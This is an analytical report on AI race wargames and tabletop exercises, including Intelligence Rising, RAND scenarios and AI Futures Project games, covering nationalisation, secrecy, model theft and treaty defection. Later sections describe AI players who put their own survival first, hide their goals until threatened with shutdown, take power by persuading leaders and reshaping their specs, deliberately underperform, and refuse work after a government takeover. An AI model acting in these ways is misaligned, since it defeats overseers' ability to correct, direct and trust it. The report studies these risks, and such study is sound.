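If rival governments both take over their AI companies, the race continues between two states with armies. The facilitators acknowledge that only a small number of games combined nationalisation with an international agreement, and that deception could still make the agreement collapse, with cyber or military conflict in the closing stage.

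The evidence that nationalisation helped is also weak for other reasons. Chinese takeovers were easier partly because facilitators ruled that they were, and the finding that China coordinated better depends on those rulings. Players in the Chinese government also tended to give safety a high priority, so their better record may be due mostly to their priorities rather than to who owned the company. A fairer test would run the same game with and without the American checks, and give players the same instructions about safety. None of the 43 games was part of such a comparison.

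Based on their experience, the facilitators still recommend that governments study nationalisation early, so that nobody has to improvise it in a crisis, and take the companies' concerns into account. They suggest that the United States prepare a legal path now, with "ample safeguards", that leaders could use at very short notice.

Taking over an AI company quickly conflicts with guarding against abuse of that power. In the game, the hurdles that slow an American takeover represent Congress and the courts, the most obvious safeguards against a president who wants to seize an AI company for his own ends. A plan that leaders can carry out in days must specify in advance what Congress and the courts can still block, or it removes them from the process.

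### Two Moonshots: a company asks the government for help

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises show how officials think about taking control of AI companies when a crisis forces the choice on them. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports that the team had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, by the time its first after-action report came out in October 2025. That report, by Joel Predd, Matt Chessen and Gregory Smith, covers six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots.

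In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that its system has crossed a performance threshold that the company claims represents AGI, and asks the government for direct support.

In Intelligence Rising, American officials usually had to court the companies. Here the company comes to the government, which is in a good position to set conditions, but the participants mostly discussed how to help. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and looked for ways to give AI companies access to proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted a framework for dealing with companies that build advanced AI, which could allow more collaboration as the technology became more powerful.

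Predd and colleagues' key takeaways include no proposal to take over the company or to merge American AI companies into one state project, though they cover the themes of the discussions and might omit a suggestion made by only one or two participants. The measures that participants favoured would still change who holds power. If the government gave money, energy and classified data only to the company that had asked, that company would gain a lead its competitors couldn't match, and the government would come to depend on it. Giving the same help to all the leading American companies would strengthen the country as a whole without favouring one company.

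Before deciding anything, participants wanted to know whether the claims were true. China's 12-month timetable depended on assumptions about what its engineers could do, and the American company's announcement relied on the company's own threshold for AGI. A company seeking public support has an obvious interest in making such a claim. Without its own experts, the government would have to let the company decide when the emergency had begun.

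The sharpest disagreements came from participants' beliefs about whether the first to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. For those who thought so, it made sense to act before all the facts were in, because a delay of a few months might be impossible to make up, while a badly designed programme could be fixed later. Participants who expected no lasting advantage saw less risk in waiting for better information. How much time people thought they had also depended on how they defined AGI.

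Predd and colleagues report that participants who believed in a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require "short-circuiting" the government's traditional processes. In the United States, those processes ordinarily include competitive bidding for contracts, legal review within agencies, and Congress's control over spending. They take months or years, and China has one year in the scenario.

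Skipping the approval of several departments and Congress concentrates power even if the government never takes over a company. The President and a few advisers would make the decisions and negotiate directly with the head of an AI company. The American checks in Intelligence Rising represent some of the same institutions. Two Moonshots has no dice rolls or opposing players to protect them, so the only resistance comes from participants who don't share the sense of urgency.

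Such resistance came mainly from concern about safety. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended slowing China down or speeding up American work. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to trade some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Participants' views of the first-mover advantage also affected how seriously they took options that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. They therefore wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last.

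### Robot Insurgency: control over the off switch

In the Robot Insurgency scenario, which begins after things have gone wrong, participants asked for a different kind of power over companies. Smith and colleagues held the four sessions within two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the fourth group consisted entirely of officials. Most of the other participants were analysts at RAND and elsewhere.

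The cyberattack in the first turn kills 26 people in Los Angeles and hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and the computers that run water and power systems. By the second turn, the AI agents behind it have begun to take over factories.

None of the four groups is on record as proposing to take over an AI company, though they discussed striking back at the agents in ways ranging from isolating an infected data centre to setting off electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. The scenario is a likelier explanation than timidity. The agents have already spread beyond their makers' control, and participants wanted better ways to find out where the agents came from and who owned them. Seizing a company would be little use if nobody knew which one to seize, or if the company couldn't call its system back.

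Participants wanted the ability to shut down specific machines. They doubted that the government could switch off everything at once, and they didn't know which systems were most at risk. A targeted shutdown would require knowing which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use across the country, as well as cooperation from the firms that make, sell and operate them. Many robots may come from abroad, so foreign manufacturers would have to take part too.

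The government would also depend on private firms for knowledge. Participants wanted to be able to examine an unfamiliar AI model quickly, but noted that most people with the necessary skills work in the private sector. Some suggested that the government build its own team, while others suggested a standing arrangement for AI companies to start work at short notice. The government would have to get information about what the agents were doing from the owners of the affected networks.

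In every run, at least some participants argued that defending against AI-enabled attacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and they wanted plans for developing these quickly. A government that followed this advice would give AI companies more work and influence during a disaster that AI had caused.

The American partnerships in Intelligence Rising often left companies free to decide when to switch a system on. Participants in Robot Insurgency wanted the government to be able to switch products off after companies had sold them. The government would not need to own the companies to have this power, which could reach much further than a takeover because shutting down vehicles, robots and public utilities would affect everyone who relied on them.

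In two of the runs, participants also discussed what the government could have done before the attack and raised concerns about security and civil rights. Hackers who took over a shutdown system could cause the damage it was meant to prevent, and hostile agents might disable it before it could be used. Some participants therefore suggested building physical switches into the machines. These would be harder to attack remotely, but this would not settle who may use them or who could overrule a government that used them against its own citizens.

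## Gaining a lead through resources, secrecy and theft

Without taking over a company, a team can get ahead by adding researchers and computing power faster than its rivals, or by hiding its own work and stealing theirs. Teams in Intelligence Rising combined these moves, and the order of the moves often mattered more than any single one.

### Researchers and computing power

In Intelligence Rising, each point of AI talent gives a team one more die to roll, so hiring is the most direct way to speed up research. Teams can pay for researchers out of their budget or attract them with soft power, according to the player slides, and some research cards also add talent. Talent gained earlier helps in more turns. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce to see what players would do when they had to compete for it. Players had already lured researchers away from each other in the earlier free-form games.

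A large lead in talent is worth more over a whole game than on a single project. Suppose one team has three points and another has six, and each of the four levels of the technology tree takes one successful project. On any one project, the smaller team succeeds 70% of the time and the larger team 91%. The chance of clearing all four levels in four turns is about 25% for the smaller team and 69% for the larger one. The larger team could instead split its researchers between two projects, and would complete both in the same turn about half the time. (These odds, like the others in this section, are illustrative. They also assume that nobody publishes, since published research helps every team.)

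Teams also bought computing power, the specialised chips that AI models need, to speed up their next round of research. The player slides have no score for computing power, so a team has to get it through a policy action, and the facilitator decides its effect.

Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, which makes computing power easier to cut off than talent. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 players, including former government officials, academics and AI researchers. About an hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players off for raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Slowing a rival can widen a lead as much as speeding up, but it gives the rival a reason to use force.

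Avin and colleagues found that in almost all of their early games, players spent as much as they could on increasingly advanced technology, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had been destabilising.

### Weapons in exchange for money or favourable rules

When an American company built autonomous weapons for its government, it gave up some immediate research for a later advantage. Researchers who work on weapons can't do basic research in the same turn, but the company can spend the government's money on hiring.

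Suppose a company assigns two of its four points of talent to weapons, and the payment lets it hire two more researchers for the next turn. Its chance of a research advance falls from 80% to 56% in the current turn, then rises to 91% in each later turn, so it makes more advances in total only if at least four turns remain, counting the current one. A game has four to six turns, so the deal speeds up the company's research only if it comes early.

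Favourable regulation may be worth having even late in the game. No score measures it, but a government that has just promised a company lighter rules is unlikely to use one of its two actions that turn to restrain it. The deal also gives the government hard power, which it can use against the other bloc or, if relations worsen, against the company. Companies often did the weapons work in secret, so a rival might not know how far the balance of power had shifted until somebody used the weapons.

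### Secret research behind public promises

A team can keep its allocation of researchers secret, so a company can announce a safety pledge and put all its researchers on RTAI in the same turn. The pledge takes up one action but no researchers.

Secrecy is most valuable near the top of the technology tree. Suppose two teams have three points of talent each, and one has just completed the last piece of research before RTAI. If it keeps the result secret, only that team can attempt RTAI on the next turn, with a 70% chance of success. If it publishes, both teams can try, and its chance of being the only one to succeed falls to 21%.

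American companies were much more likely than Chinese companies to deceive their own government, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. This is probably partly because the Chinese company's players sat with their government's players and had little chance or reason to hide anything, while American companies could plan on their own.

This comparison covers only deception within a bloc. If Tencent hides a project from Washington with Beijing's full knowledge, it hasn't deceived its own government, but the project is still hidden from everyone else. The facilitators' finding therefore shows only that the Chinese teams' secrets stayed inside the bloc, not that those teams were more open. A secret project at Alphabet takes power away from the American government, while a secret that China and Tencent share strengthens both against the rest of the world.

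### Cyber power and stolen models

A single cyber power score covers both hacking and defence, so a team that neglects it is less able to steal and easier to steal from.

The slides don't specify how to resolve a theft. One plausible way is for each side to roll one die per point of cyber power, with the thief succeeding if it rolls more 5s and 6s than the victim. The thief would succeed 33% of the time with three points each, and 63% of the time with six against the victim's three. Holding that lead for a full turn would also win the game outright, so a team close to a cyber victory is usually in a good position to steal.

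The theft's effect on the race depends on who has more researchers, because the thief gets the victim's research but still needs its own talent to finish. Suppose only one company, an American one with six points of talent, can attempt RTAI. It has a 91% chance of finishing that turn. If a Chinese team with three points steals the research in time to make its own attempt, there is a 64% chance that both finish, a 27% chance that only the American company does, and a 6% chance that only the Chinese team does.

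If the team with six points is the thief, the same odds favour it, and the theft can give it a lead that its own research hadn't. A thief with fewer researchers can also gain a lead by damaging the victim's ability to continue.

The rules may help explain why, late in the game, one bloc so often led in research while the other led in cyber power. Research depends mainly on talent, and American companies had more of it. A team can build cyber power with policy actions, and every team gets two a turn, however few researchers it has. A Chinese bloc that can't catch up in talent can therefore focus on cyber power, partly in secret, while American players use their actions on regulation or disputes with their own companies. The mismatch also matters more late in the game, because by then the bloc leading in research has something worth stealing.

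In this position, both sides have a reason to act first, because either lead could be worthless a turn later. The research leader may finish RTAI and make its rival's hacking ability irrelevant, or the cyber leader may steal the research first. A deal is difficult because neither can easily prove that it has stopped. Researchers can carry on in secret, and a hacker who promises restraint may already have a copy of the research.

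### One game from start to finish

Gruetzemacher, who ran one online game, and several of its players published accounts soon afterwards that show how these moves fit together. It was probably the remote game of 27 February 2021, one of the 43 in the facilitators' study. Two people played the United States, and one person each played China, Tencent and Alphabet. China's player had played before.

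China's player started making secret moves in the first turn and committed large resources to them. He rolled badly in the first two rounds, but the moves brought recurring benefits that gradually gave China a powerful advantage in cyber power. He also contacted Tencent's player early, who was happy to work with him. In public he complained that AI was advancing dangerously fast, and he used four points of soft power to press the United States and Alphabet to share their technology in return for China's good behaviour.

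Alphabet spent part of its budget on hiring researchers, used a round to develop products that would refill the budget, and then advertised itself as a responsible company, hoping to attract more talent.

Meanwhile the American team spent three turns, or six years of game time, on an international agreement to stop most research into more capable AI. The players called it the Singapore Agreement after the voice channel where they negotiated it. The United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and everyone's safety research would be public. A clash off Taiwan in which both sides lost ships nearly ended the talks, but the fighting died down because the agreement depended on peace.

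The agreement had no arbiter, and it didn't bind the companies that no player represented, such as OpenAI, so the facilitator kept moving their research forward. China's position was also better than the Americans realised. An early draft had included a ban on hacking and required China to give up a point of cyber power. When the American player asked for a revised draft in a hurry, China's player left that line out, and the American signed without noticing. China's player later described this as a "sneaky example" of his conduct, but he also wrote that he had neglected to copy the line, so it's unclear how deliberate the omission was.

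China's cyber lead then grew so large that China might win. The American team wanted Alphabet to close the gap by developing autonomous cyber weapons, and promised to ignore the company's breach of the agreement. Alphabet's player instead used the permission to research human-level decision-making, the last step before AGI. He had the most researchers and had done the most safety work, he expected one of the companies outside the agreement to reach RTAI if he didn't, and he had persuaded the American team to put all its own talent into safety research.

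He did this research openly. He had wanted to keep it secret but hadn't understood how, and by the time he asked, he had already assigned his researchers, so Gruetzemacher ruled that it was too late. He also believed the research would be enough to win, but he still needed another successful project to build AGI.

The other players were appalled. The American team had already used both of its actions and had about two minutes to think of something. One of its players wrote that he could have blurted out an order to send the army into Alphabet but didn't think of it in time.

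China still had its actions available. It used three points of hard power to attack Alphabet's headquarters in California and seven points of cyber power to damage the company's servers and block an American military response. China's player had been considering anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher told him privately that the world would accept military force.

The attack left Alphabet with one researcher point. American voters, angry about the broken agreement, had elected Senator Tom Cotton as president. The American players offered to join a coalition under Chinese leadership, but a dice roll decided that Congress would refuse. They then backed Alphabet's attempt at AGI, which had a one in three chance with one point under the rule in the slides, and it failed. Cotton also attacked China's technology companies and cyber forces with nuclear weapons, but China's cyber power was already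 too widespread for this to destroy it. Gruetzemacher later told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game.

That gave the coalition a decisive strategic advantage. China chose to develop Comprehensive AI Services, spent years checking its safety procedures, and passed its safety roll on a ten-sided die. China then used the system to establish a communist world government under its leadership.

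The ending doesn't quite fit the facilitators' statement that no team with RTAI delayed using it because of immediate safety concerns. If this game was one of the 43, China seems to have done nearly that. The facilitators may have been thinking of teams that had a finished system and a rival close behind. By the time China spent years on checks, nobody was left who could overtake it.

### What the players made of it

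Both sides had acted in bad faith under the agreement, and the one that hid its preparations won. China's player concluded that opportunists who make token gestures of goodwill while quietly building power can beat people who are open about their good intentions. He thought the American players had behaved most morally and ended up worst off. But he admitted that his experience had given him an unfair advantage, and he suspected that he had been more calculating about foreign influence than real Chinese leaders, who care more about keeping their positions at home.

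Alphabet's player considered the open research his biggest mistake. Secrecy would have let him roll for AGI with all of his researchers on the next turn, before China had an obvious reason to attack. With five points of talent, for example, he would have had an 87% chance of building it, although he would still have had to make the safety roll. China's reaction shocked him because the companies outside the agreement had been doing similar research for years without punishment.

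Gruetzemacher found the open breach unrealistic too. He thought Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project from the US government, since the company had more cyber power, and wrote that he would have let dice decide if the move hadn't surprised him. The ending therefore depended on a ruling he might have made differently with more time.

The American player who had offered to look the other way regretted it most. He was unnerved by how easily he had given up on cooperation for a slim chance of winning, and realised too late that he should have preferred a Chinese victory to a disaster for everyone. He partly blamed the victory conditions. As he understood them, either one team could win or everybody could lose, and he wanted a version that all the teams could win together.

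## Games in which the AI system is a player

In Intelligence Rising, an AI escapes its makers when a dice roll fails, and the game ends. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, a participant plays the AI and can bargain, deceive, refuse work or take sides throughout the game. Control can pass to the AI or to whoever gives it instructions. Players have described one game that AIs won, one that humans won, and one in which the AIs behaved fairly well but the United States and China went to war anyway.

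### An AI that puts its own survival first

In a June 2025 post in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, Adler called his session "my afternoon as a rogue artificial intelligence." His dice had given the AI a goal that put its own survival above the good of humanity.

Other players would find such a goal hard to detect, because the AI has little reason to behave differently from one that shares human values until somebody threatens to switch it off or replace it. The AI becomes more capable every round, so a company that finds nothing wrong early on may discover the problem only when it can no longer win the confrontation. Each successor the AI helps to train also threatens it, because the successor may not care whether the older system keeps running.

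Adler expected his plans as the AI to be worse than a real superintelligence's, which would make the exercise underestimate what an AI could do. But the facilitator decides whether the AI's moves work, usually in a hurry, and a facilitator who thinks a superhuman AI would be almost unstoppable can more than make up for a human player's weaker plans. A participant in another session, which lasted over six hours, complained that the response to players' creative strategies depended on how much time the game master had for quick rulings.

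The dice also affect how often the AI ends up in control. Suppose it takes over in 60% of the games in which its goals conflict with human interests, and in 10% of the others. If half of all draws produce conflicting goals, AIs take over in 35% of games. If only a fifth do, AIs take over in 20%, even though the players are no better at stopping them. These odds, like the others in this section, are illustrative. A count of AI takeovers would therefore mean little without the organisers' list of possible goals.

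### A war despite well-behaved AIs

Good values in the AI don't guarantee a good ending. Nathan Labenz took part in a game that Kokotajlo helped organise at a conference in Berkeley in November 2024, several months before the AI 2027 forecast came out. Days later, in the episode *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* of his AI podcast, The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz said the game included a war between the United States and China although the AIs were "relatively benign".

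The game was set in 2027, and Labenz was struck by how much of the story depended on Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. This concentration of power exists before any AI takes over. If two people make the important decisions, a bad judgement by either can start a war, and a helpful AI can only advise them.

In the same conversation, Labenz discussed an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had proposed that democracies use AI to gain an overwhelming advantage and then offer their adversaries a deal. Labenz objected that nobody had specified the terms, including whether the Chinese government would survive. The terms could matter a great deal for peace, because a government that expects to lose power under the deal has little to lose by attacking before its rival's advantage is complete.

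### One pause that worked and one that never began

One player described two sessions that tested what happens when one government is unusually worried about AI. In the first, the American leadership was more competent and more afraid of AI than the player expects the real leadership to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

The AIs easily won the second session, "Optimal China", in which China had the same competence and fear and found both human extinction and American dominance unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players expected their real counterparts to.

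The player attributed the difference mainly to bargaining power. The United States had more computing power and more international influence. When it proposed a pause in the first game, it was giving up a race it would probably have won, and China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil wouldn't support it because they were afraid to oppose the Americans. In the second game, China wanted a pause, and the United States could refuse and keep its lead.

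A small calculation shows why China's caution counted for so little. Suppose American leaders believe that racing carries a risk *t* of an AI takeover, and that the United States will control the future if no takeover happens. A pause would cut the risk to 5% but give China a share *s* of the future. If the leaders want the largest expected share for their own country, they should accept the pause when

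0.95 × (1 − *s*) ≥ 1 − *t*

American leaders who think the risk of racing is 50% should be willing to give China up to 47% of the future. At a 10% risk they should give up only about 5%, and at a 5% risk, nothing. China expects to get nothing if it loses the race, so it gains from any share. The deal therefore depends on how dangerous the American leaders think AI is, and China's own estimate doesn't appear in the formula.

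In Optimal China, China was ahead on safety and put every resource into catching up on computing power, but it still had nothing to offer an American government that was in the lead and didn't care about the risk. China also wanted more than a share, because a pause that left the United States dominant would have failed one of its two aims.

One of the organisers thought China could have pushed harder for a deal early on, and wanted to try the scenario again. The formula gives this some support if pushing harder includes making threats. If China had a 30% chance of wrecking the American project and leaving everyone with nothing, even American leaders who put the risk at 5% should offer up to 30% of the future to remove the threat. But a threat can also start the war it was meant to avoid, and China had little time to build one up because the exercise begins only about nine months before superintelligence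 (AI far better than the best people at nearly everything).

These were single games, and the players may have differed in skill as well as in role. The AI's goals were also drawn at random, so an easier AI could explain part of the first result. The bargaining problem, however, doesn't depend on chance. To separate the two effects, the organisers would have to run both scenarios several times with the same AI goals.

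The AI Futures Project later published its own proposal for a pause, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Rodriguez and Cox summarise it on the EA Forum as a verified deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040 and spreads the technology's power widely. The first of the two games used a similar scenario. ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* dates the proposal to July 2026 and explains that the two countries would stop developing new models in 2029 but keep using existing ones. The plan would also spread computing power and robot production to other countries so that no state or company has a monopoly.

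The need for such measures shows that power can become concentrated even when the humans win. A pause can prevent an AI takeover and still leave two governments in charge of everything. According to ITmedia, the proposal warns that even if researchers make AI follow human intentions, a dictator or a few company heads could keep the benefits.

### Advisers that every leader needs

The AIs in Optimal China took over without needing an army. The player concluded that an AI can win by persuasion fairly early in the game, when it is very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman.

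Once AI advice is good enough, a president or chief executive who refuses it will lose to one who takes it, so every important leader ends up with an AI adviser. The AIs can then use any conflict between humans to pursue their own goals. For example, an adviser might tell a president that a rival is about to attack and recommend giving the AI more computing power. The rival's adviser can make the same recommendation. Each leader gains an advantage or at least avoids falling behind, while both become more dependent on AI.

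In this form of takeover, the AI gains power because the people in office rely on it to tell them what is happening and what they can do about it. Every office remains in place, the president still signs the orders, and the number of companies and governments stays the same.

Persuasion can also remove the limits on an AI that follows its rules. The game used OpenAI's model spec, a document that describes how the company's models should behave. An AI may have its own goals but still obey the spec and accept correction. If it can influence the people who write the spec, they may gradually rewrite it to fit the AI's goals, so that the AI can achieve them without breaking a rule.

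The AI in this game sought power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests missed its power-seeking because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway. The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, partly because realistic settings for them are hard to build.

The player doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. This doubt matters because someone in a tabletop exercise has to decide whether a leader believes the AI adviser. A human player can refuse to be persuaded, as a real president can, but players who came to learn about AI risk may be quicker to accept that their character would give in. Even so, the player who raised the doubt thought it important to design AIs that avoid undue influence over their users, since a real AI might follow its rules and still be highly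 persuasive.

### A struggle over who instructs the AI

In Optimal China, people inside an American AI company fought for control of it. It became important who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work.

One of the AI's goals was to follow the spec. To the extent that it did, it put principles such as human rights first and the system prompt second, so whoever wrote the prompt directed the AI within those principles. A faction with the legal right to run the company but no access to the computers would therefore have been in a weaker position than rivals who had that access.

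The principles offer some protection. An AI with these priorities should refuse to help an executive imprison opponents, but it might obey an order to lock a rival executive out of the company's systems, because a struggle between two executives doesn't necessarily violate anyone's human rights. The AI would need a way to know whose instructions were legitimate, and the person typing could lie about that.

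Control over the instructions may also explain how a game can end with one human ruler. According to the description of the Win-Win Podcast's *#39* (2025), an interview with Kokotajlo about his exercises, many of these games finish with "one person taking over the world". A podcast description is a poor basis for estimating how often this happens, but it suggests that the organisers have seen dramatic endings other than AI takeovers.

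People who seize power normally need many others to carry out their orders. If a plan needs 20 people and each has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is only 12%. If AIs do most of the work and the plan needs only two people, that chance rises to 81%. Obedient AI therefore removes a non-legal check on power, the ability of subordinates to refuse orders.

Making AIs less obedient has its own risk, because an AI that can reject its operator's instructions may also reject attempts to correct it or shut it down. The player favoured designing AIs that stay open to correction. This protects people from the AI, but the problem of who corrects it remains.

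### How many AI factions there would be

A reader of the player's account objected that the game had too few AIs with separate goals. The reader argued that much of what an AI tries to do today comes from its system prompt and the software around it, while the spec mostly sets limits, so copies of one model can pursue different goals for different users. The reader expected thousands or millions of such AIs, all equally intelligent, and thought a game with one to four prompts greatly narrowed the range.

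This objection matters for the concentration of power because a million AIs with different goals might check each other. An AI that works for a newspaper could expose an equally intelligent AI that is helping a general plan a coup.

The organiser who replied accepted that there would be many goals, but said the resources behind them would be very unequal. In the game, the AIs running in OpenAI's data centres had nearly the same system prompt, with variants designed to work together towards the company's goals. They made up 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly more than half at one point. The five largest factions held about 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people, so the organiser thought it reasonable to model the world as one to four AI factions and many minor AIs that could cause trouble or give warnings but had no significant power.

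The effective number of factions, a standard measure of concentration, can be used to check the organiser's figures. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of the factions' shares of the total. It equals 10 for ten equal factions and 1 when one faction has everything.

| Share of the largest faction | Average share of the next four | Effective number of factions |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.5% | About 6 |
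| 50% | 10% | About 3 |

The table assumes that five factions hold 90% throughout, that the four behind the largest are equal, and that thousands of tiny AIs share the rest. On these assumptions, the world would have started with about six serious factions of similar size, somewhat more than the organiser's estimate of one to four. That estimate fits better once the largest faction has half of everything and all the others would have to unite to match it.

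Another participant in the discussion said the game had tried to represent the public's AIs. In one phase, the company kept its best model to itself, so one AI with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of the rest. In another, the public had access to the most advanced AIs. The public's AIs didn't change the outcome, though the participant thought they could have if there had been a pause.

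The two sides disagree mostly about what companies do with their computers. A company's AIs act as one faction if it uses the computers for its own research and plans, but as thousands if it rents most of them to customers who each give separate instructions. The 90% figure is convincing for a period when companies keep their best models private, and less so when they sell access widely. But a company can end its customers' access in a crisis, so many factions could become few very quickly.

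In AI 2027, one fictional company, OpenBrain, dominates the American industry. The organisers have since written about a closer race. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, each only one month behind, because several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Three leading companies would spread power more widely than one, but that is still much closer to the handful the organiser mentioned than to the millions the reader mentioned.

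Shares of computing power can also change quickly. In Optimal China, non-nuclear missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which produces most new chips, far more important. If Taiwan adds 3% to the world's computing power each month and the strikes destroy three quarters of it, one month of production equals 12% of what remains. Whoever receives those chips could overtake the old leader within months. The player suggested that a new kind of AI that needs new chips could have the same effect.

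### AIs that refuse to work

An AI can have power over a government without taking it over. In one AI 2027 game, the Trump administration took control of the leading American company, and the company's AI responded by refusing to do any more capabilities research until people it trusted were in charge. It was still willing to sabotage China's progress.

The refusal weakens the case for nationalisation, because taking over the company didn't give the government control of the work. The government owned the computers and gave the orders, but the AI could withhold the research the race depended on. According to a participant, the AI followed its company's spec, including its concern for a flourishing human future, and doubted that its new leaders did the same. Even with good values, the AI was trying to decide who should govern the project, which is a considerable power for an unelected system.

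The participant thought the game was unrealistic because the AI began with an optimistic mix of goals. It followed the spec, and its only other tendency was to cheat for short-term rewards.

Players also tell a story about a Western AI that shared human values, though the other players did not know it. Whenever Western governments tried to draw out its abilities, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming, which horrified them. After the game, the AI's player explained that it had been aiming for a smooth transition to a world with AGI. The humans had lost control over the pace of development and could not tell whether they should be relieved.

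In another game, all the AIs had goals that conflicted with human interests, but they refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't expect to be able to control the resulting superintelligences. Like their makers, they risked creating a more capable successor that didn't share their goals.

Sceptics of this ending point out that AIs would also face the pressures that make companies race. An AI may expect that if it holds back, another company's AI will go ahead. Training also rewards AIs for being productive researchers, which could bias them towards believing that their methods for controlling a successor will work. Unanimous refusal also becomes less likely as the number of factions grows. If each leading AI has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, all of them refuse 51% of the time when there are three and 33% of the time when there are five.

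The reply is that many humans race because they are unsure whether the danger is real. As AIs become more capable, they should get better at settling that question and at coordinating with each other, while human abilities stay the same.

Whether an AI would keep refusing depends on how hard it is to give a successor the right goals. If an AI slightly more capable than people can solve that problem, it has no reason to stop there, and the race resumes with successors loyal to the AI. Those who expect AIs to refuse would count even this as partial support for their view, provided the AI solves the problem first instead of continuing the capabilities research its company ordered.

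## What other players did to prevent it

In Intelligence Rising, teams trying to stop a rival attacked it more often than they made a deal with it. The facilitators saw attacks by the team or bloc in second place as RTAI came within reach in "quite a few games", but agreements to slow down or develop RTAI jointly in only a few. Some players also paused early or championed safety, and American elections sometimes replaced the people in charge, with mixed results.

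### Attacks by the runner-up

A runner-up could act only if it knew, from published research or spying, that the leader was close. In one example from *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, China and Tencent find out that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI and launch a joint cyber operation to either halt the project or prepare to steal the system if it works. In another, the American government, with Microsoft's help, attacks a secret Tencent project.

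Halting a project leaves nobody with RTAI for the time being, while stealing it gives the runner-up some or all of the leader's power. The facilitators don't report how many attackers wanted to halt a project and how many wanted to steal one.

States and companies that expected an attack sometimes spent an action on pooling their cyber power. Even when pooling closed the gap with the attacker, the dice could still let the attack through. Suppose each side rolls one die per point of cyber power, and the attacker needs more successes than the defender. An attacker with six points then beats a defender with six pooled points 38% of the time. (These odds, like the others in this section, are illustrative.)

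Armed force seldom mattered much before the end of the game. When it did, the fighting was usually over Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports slowed research at American companies but didn't stop it, and the American response lowered global stability even when the fighting didn't spread. In the last turns, the runner-up also used force to delay the leader.

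Attacking the leader could remove it from the race without stopping another player from taking control. In the 2021 game with the Singapore Agreement, China's strike left Alphabet with a single point of researchers, and China went on to rule the world.

Attacks also made a good ending less likely. The facilitators write that military conflict never improved the last stage of a game. It deprived the teams of data centres, researchers and safety research, and gave whoever was still in the race a strong reason to deploy a system in a hurry. There was often little room for further damage to global stability, which starts at 7 out of 10 and had often dropped to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. All four teams lose if it reaches zero.

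Being careful about safety was not enough to protect the leaders. The facilitators frequently saw a state that was behind start a conflict that undid strong safety work, because it feared the winner's values would become permanent. Carelessness could also provoke an attack, as when China used force because American companies were neglecting safety.

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise reacted similarly. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions held in 2025, in which RAND analysts, outside experts and some former senior security officials played advisers to the American president. They learned that a new Chinese AI system was finding and repairing weaknesses in software, and that American spies were losing access to Chinese networks as a result. A week later in the scenario, cyberattacks hit American industry, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan's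 systems failed as a typhoon approached.

Many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use the remaining access before it disappeared. Some suggested an intelligence operation to obtain the model. Several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it", although the group didn't know whether the Chinese state, an AI outside its operators' control or someone else had launched the attacks.

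These participants had no victory conditions, so Intelligence Rising's rules probably aren't the only reason the runner-up wants to attack. However, they only recommended action. Nobody played China, and no facilitator had to decide whether the sabotage worked or how China retaliated.

### Treaties and secret defection

Races often led to negotiations in the last turns, when the two states had little time and usually couldn't agree on terms. When they did reach a hurried agreement, somebody often broke it, and cyberattacks or fighting followed in the closing minutes.

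When teams agreed to slow down or to build RTAI together, the facilitator could run a defection check. He secretly asked each party whether it was complying with the treaty or only pretending to. He also indicated how easy cheating would be, based on how much effort the parties had put into verifying each other's compliance. Usually at least one party with substantial research resources defected.

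Suppose two blocs agree to wait until they have a system with a 90% chance of being safe, and then to share control of it equally. If sole control of a safe system is worth 100 to a bloc, complying is worth 45. A bloc that cheats without being caught gains sole control, but its hurried system has only a 60% chance of being safe, so cheating is worth 60. If the other bloc catches it, the resulting conflict leaves the cheater with 10. Cheating is therefore the better choice whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%.

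That threshold assumes the other bloc is complying. A bloc that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat too, because complying alone means losing the race. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses several mathematical models of this kind to set out the players' possible strategies and what each player is likely to do.

Larger treaties are more fragile. If each of four parties has an 80% chance of complying, all four comply only 41% of the time. The teams tempted to cheat are mainly those with many researchers, because a team with one point of talent can't do much with a secret project. In the facilitators' example, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

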